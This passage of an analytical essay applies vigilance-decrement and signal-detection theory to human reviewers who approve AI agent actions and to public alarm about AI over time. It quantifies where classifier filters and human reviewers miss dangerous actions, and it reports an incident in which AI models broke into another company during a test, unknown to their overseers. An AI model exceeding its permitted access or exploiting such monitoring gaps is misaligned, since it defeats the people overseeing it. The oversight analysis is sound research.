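With 1,000 benign cases per period, a pure criterion shift that cuts false alarms from 50 to 18 produces a drop of about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. Lapses on 19% of cases cut false alarms from 50 to 41, a drop of only about one standard error. Comparing false alarms between periods can therefore identify growing caution of this size, but it can't distinguish those lapses from a loss of sensitivity that leaves false alarms at 50.

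The test needs some faults that are hard to miss, because more benign cases wouldn't fully solve the problem. A reviewer with no lapses, but whose d′ had fallen to 2.13 and whose criterion had become slightly stricter, would have the same hit and false-alarm rates as the reviewer with lapses.

The next table adds obvious faults, which have a d′ of 5 at the start. Its figures are calculated assuming that weaker discrimination reduces d′ by the same proportion for obvious and subtle faults, and that a reviewer approves any case seen during a lapse.

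| | Subtle faults found | Obvious faults found | False alarms per 1,000 benign cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 80% | Nearly 100% | 50 |
| Growing caution | 65% | Nearly 100% | 18 |
| Weaker discrimination | 65% | 99% | 50 |
| Lapses on 19% of cases | 65% | 81% | 41 |

With 50 obvious faults per period, a reviewer with these lapses would miss about nine, and the other reviewers would probably miss none or one. The faults must be obvious, but only to someone who reads the case. If they stand out at a glance, they may restore the attention they are meant to test, and if they look artificial, the reviewer will learn to recognize the test.

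An organization could also ask reviewers to rate how likely each case is to contain a fault, and then count even slight suspicions as reports. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) used a similar scale, on which people rated two photographs from "certainly different" to "certainly the same" person. This gives d′ and c at six cutoffs. At a false-alarm rate of about 24%, the reviewer whose d′ had fallen to 2.13 would find 92% of subtle faults. The reviewer with lapses would find only 79%, assuming that they rate unread cases as certainly safe.

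### How many faults to plant

A test needs about 135 planted faults per period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 65%. Adding that many to 1,000 benign cases would make faults 12% of the total, which could change the behaviour being tested. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed fewer targets and made more false alarms when targets were more common, as they did in the laboratory experiments on signal rates.

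To keep faults at 2%, an organization would need about 6,750 cases per period. It could spread them over 68 reviewers, each seeing about 100 cases, two of them with planted faults. This would measure decline in the group but not in individual reviewers. Because reviewers differ, the organization should compare the same people early and late in their shifts, and vary which faults come early.

Cases assumed to be benign also need checking. If 5% of them contain unnoticed faults, some of the alarms counted as false are correct. The apparent false-alarm rate would then start at 8.8% and fall to 8% if only discrimination weakened. That drop is nearly as large as the one from lapses, so an organization that doesn't know which cases are benign could confuse weaker discrimination with lapses.

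### Fewer cases, or more reviewers

A filter can make dangerous actions less rare among those a person reviews. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its classifier stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and 83% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions include ten dangerous ones. This filter would stop about 48 of the 10,000, including about eight of the dangerous ones, so the dangerous share of what the reviewer sees would rise from 0.1% to 17%.

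Expectancy theory predicts that this reviewer will be much less cautious, and they will have time to investigate. But they will never see the dangerous actions that the filter lets through. Auto mode doesn't send every blocked action to a person, because Claude usually tries to find a safer way to continue. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier may be worse than a person who carefully checks every action, and doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes systems.

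Adding reviewers helps only if the organization combines their judgments sensibly. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, combining more people's judgments usually reduced errors, but not when individuals missed more than half of the rare targets. Majority voting explains this exception, because if three reviewers each independently miss 60% of faults, the majority misses 65%. If any one reviewer can stop an action, the group misses only 22% of faults, but individual false-alarm rates of 5% become a group rate of 14%.

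These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, but people and filters may tend to miss the same commands. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people blocked 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode also blocked, but only 5% of those that it allowed. Human approval therefore added less protection beyond the filter than the overall figure of 13.6% suggests.

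## Can the decrement explain falling alarm about AI over months or years?

Most surveys suggest that alarm about AI hasn't fallen, so there may be no decline for the vigilance decrement to explain. Someone who watches for rare signals usually reports fewer of them after half an hour. If a society watching for danger from AI did the same over several years, warnings would alarm people at first and then lose their effect.

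### Has concern about AI fallen?

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports six years of survey answers on how Americans feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports more change after 2023. The share of Americans who thought that AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

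| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, all adults | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good, all adults | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| AI does more harm than good, ages 18 to 29 | 30% | 36% | 47% |

The drop from 40% to 31% is the only fall in the table large enough to need explaining, and fatigue is a poor explanation for it. Adults under 30 became more negative over the same two years. If they make up about a fifth of all adults, the figure for everyone older must have dropped by about 13 points. If fatigue were the cause, we would still need to explain why older people tired of the subject while younger people didn't, and why much of the older group's concern came back within a year. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found a similar split. Concern rose mainly between 2021 and 2023 among people aged 30 and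 over, but it is still rising among younger adults.

AI researchers have become more worried too, if anything. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). In the next round, from December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3% (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

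The median doubled, but the mean barely changed. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and across three versions of the question only 51% of researchers gave an answer of 10% or more. The median could therefore have doubled because fairly few people moved from 5% to 10%. Only about one in ten invited researchers replied. Their answers are also nearly two years old now, so they can't show what experts thought in 2025 and 2026.

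Other recent polls found widespread concern, though a single poll can't show a trend. The Los Angeles Times reported that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The repeated questions from Pew and Gallup are much broader and also capture worries about jobs, so alarm about dangerous AI could have fallen while general concern held steady.

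Public attention to the risk of an AI catastrophe may have dipped as well. A Bloomberg article from September 2026, which Insider.gr published in a Greek version, says that people who predicted such a catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, while most of the attention went to AI's economic promise and risks. This is a journalist's impression, not a measurement, but someone might want to use the vigilance decrement to explain this kind of decline.

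### Why fatigue during a watch doesn't extend to years

A laboratory watch lasts minutes or hours. The experimenter decides beforehand what counts as a signal and knows when each one appears, and the watcher does little else until the session ends. Nobody watches for danger from AI in this way for years. People sleep, go on holiday, and think about AI mostly when something brings it up.

The main problem with the analogy is that people rest. Even short breaks reduced the decrement in the laboratory, and if a night's sleep restores detection, the loss can't build up from month to month. Accumulating fatigue would also have worsened performance on the later days of Reece's five-day experiment, but by then her control groups no longer showed a decrement. Her groups were very small, however.

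People may well tire of a subject over months, and a safety team may become discouraged after years of warnings that nobody acts on. Experiments in which people keep watch for half an hour aren't evidence for either. Institutions are even less like the single watcher in these experiments, because new staff replace tired ones. A regulator can also drop a risk because of a budget cut or an election, without anyone becoming less attentive.

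Another difference is that survey respondents report a general level of concern, while watchers report individual events. A level of concern is closer to an estimate of how common and serious the danger is, so a fall in concern would be more like a change in the beliefs that set the criterion than a fall in hits. Nobody can calculate a hit rate for the public, because there is no agreed list of the real dangers.

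### Learning that danger is rare

Unlike fatigue during a session, a criterion can change with the perceived rate of danger over any period. Someone who expected frequent disasters and has seen few has good reason to become less alarmed.

A hypothetical office receives reports of AI incidents and decides which to investigate. Its staff have a d′ of 2 and always use the best criterion given what they believe. At first they think that 10% of reports are serious, and later they learn that only 1% are.

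| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Believed share of serious reports | Serious reports investigated | Harmless reports investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| Equal | 1% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 100 times as high | 10% | 99% | 58% |
| 100 times as high | 1% | 84% | 16% |

Even if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the staff should investigate far fewer reports once they know the true rate, because the best cutoff rises by 1.2 standard deviations however the two errors are weighted. So high stakes don't make it a mistake to become less alarmed on learning that danger is rare, but they do affect how alarmed people should remain. If a miss is 100 times as bad and the staff treat the two errors as equal, they will miss 90% of the serious reports, when the best cutoff would miss 16%.

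It is less clear how much people can learn from a quiet period. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an AI disaster is equally likely to be 10% a year or 1% a year. Five years without a disaster are 1.6 times as probable at the lower rate (0.99⁵ divided by 0.90⁵), so this person should now be 62% confident in the lower rate, a modest increase from 50%. The increase should be smaller still if AI systems have become more capable in the meantime, because the record of older systems is a poor guide to newer ones.

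People also don't hear about every AI incident, so Baker's vicious circle could operate over years. Each incident they miss would make danger seem rarer, which would make them less ready to notice the next one.

### When incidents become more common

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The OpenAI researchers running the test hadn't known about the break-in, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr. Anyone who had judged the danger by the incidents known in June would have relied on an incomplete count.

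Expectancy theory predicts that people will become more ready to report danger after such disclosures. The same article describes fears of catastrophe returning to public debate within two months, which fits this prediction but not a decline that continues with time. More disclosures don't necessarily mean more incidents, since companies may have looked harder or become more willing to publish. But expectations depend on how common people think incidents are, so disclosures alone could change them.

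The polls provide only a weak test, because Pew's 2026 survey ended about a month before OpenAI's disclosure and the later polls asked different questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September poll, reports rising concern, which at least fits what expectancy theory predicts.

However, people sometimes react to a change in frequency in the opposite way. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, whereas a conservative shift would have made them stricter about what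 counted as blue.

The effect persisted when the experimenters warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they offered the five most consistent students $10 each. It also appeared in more complex judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, students began to see milder faces as threatening. In the last study, 84 students decided whether to approve proposals for scientific experiments. When unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

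If people judge AI incidents in this way, a safer period wouldn't necessarily reduce alarm, because they would start to treat lesser incidents as dangerous. For 2026, the effect of more frequent incidents may matter more. When blue dots rose from 6% to 50% in another version of the experiment, students became less likely to call borderline dots blue. Similarly, a breach that would have shocked people in 2023 might seem ordinary after several others. Expectancy theory predicts that people will report danger more often as incidents become more common, while Levari and colleagues' results suggest that they will report fewer of the borderline cases.

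Feedback seems to affect which of these happens. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge dots with and without feedback after each answer. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people became more conservative with feedback and more liberal without it, while d′ changed little. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "blue" less often, mistake this for an error, and try to correct it.

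Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because many people in vigilance experiments get none during the watch and still grow more cautious. Clear definitions may also matter, since experimenters tell a watcher exactly what a signal is, whereas the students had to decide for themselves where blue began. But in a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people saw a written definition and examples beforehand, and those who started without feedback still widened the category when its members became rarer.

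People rarely get clear feedback on their judgments about AI incidents, and they disagree about what counts as dangerous. These judgments may therefore resemble those in the coloured-dot task more than those in Mackworth's clock task, but this is only a guess. The students' judgments changed within a single session, so extending the result to years requires the same kind of extrapolation as extending the vigilance decrement.

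### Rating the same reports again

None of this evidence shows whether people have become worse at telling serious incidents from trivial ones. If they had, their ratings of the two would move closer together, but a survey about general concern doesn't include ratings of incidents.

In a better test, the same people would read the same set of incident reports every six months, rate how serious each incident is, and say whether it needs investigating. The set would contain serious and harmless incidents, including a few so serious that any attentive reader would flag them. Researchers would hide the dates so people couldn't dismiss an incident because it was old and nothing had come of it.

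Researchers would interpret the results as they would those for planted faults. People with a stricter criterion would flag fewer reports, both serious and harmless. People whose discrimination had weakened would flag fewer serious reports but no fewer harmless ones, and inattentive people would miss some of the unmistakable cases.

If the reports were shuffled, ordinary fatigue would show up as fewer flags towards the end of each session and a recovery by the next. Researchers should also ask people how common they think serious incidents are. Under expectancy theory, people whose criterion has become stricter should think incidents have become rarer. If they think incidents have become more common, they have probably narrowed their idea of danger, as the students narrowed their idea of blue.

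Following the same people is feasible. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) re-interviewed 1,241 of the 1,330 people it had surveyed about four months earlier. Data from that many people could also help distinguish causes that are hard to tell apart in one watcher's results. Suppose people at first flag 84% of serious reports and 16% of harmless ones, and later flag only 69% of the serious ones. A stricter criterion would cut flags on harmless reports to 7%, and inattention would cut them to 13%, while weaker discrimination with the same criterion would leave them at 16%. If each of the 1,241 people rated ten harmless reports, the difference between 16% and 13% would be about six standard errors, treating the answers as independent.

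Choosing the reports would be harder than finding the people. Researchers would have to decide which incidents were serious, preferably from their known consequences, because a panel of experts may have shifted its own criterion. Participants would remember some reports, so researchers would need to rotate several equivalent sets and leave out famous cases such as the Hugging Face break-in. If half the reports are serious, participants may also adjust their judgments to that mix, as the students did with the dots, which could hide a change in how they judge incidents in everyday life.

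Suppose the test works and people flag fewer reports of every kind, with d′ still at 2 and c up from 0 to 0.5. Then β has risen from 1 to about 2.7. If the old criterion was right, the new one is right only if the odds against a report being serious have grown 2.7-fold, or if a miss now matters that much less compared with a false alarm. But the old criterion may have been wrong. The ratings don't measure how often such incidents lead to harm or how bad the harm would be, so we can't tell from them whether people used to worry too much or now worry too little.
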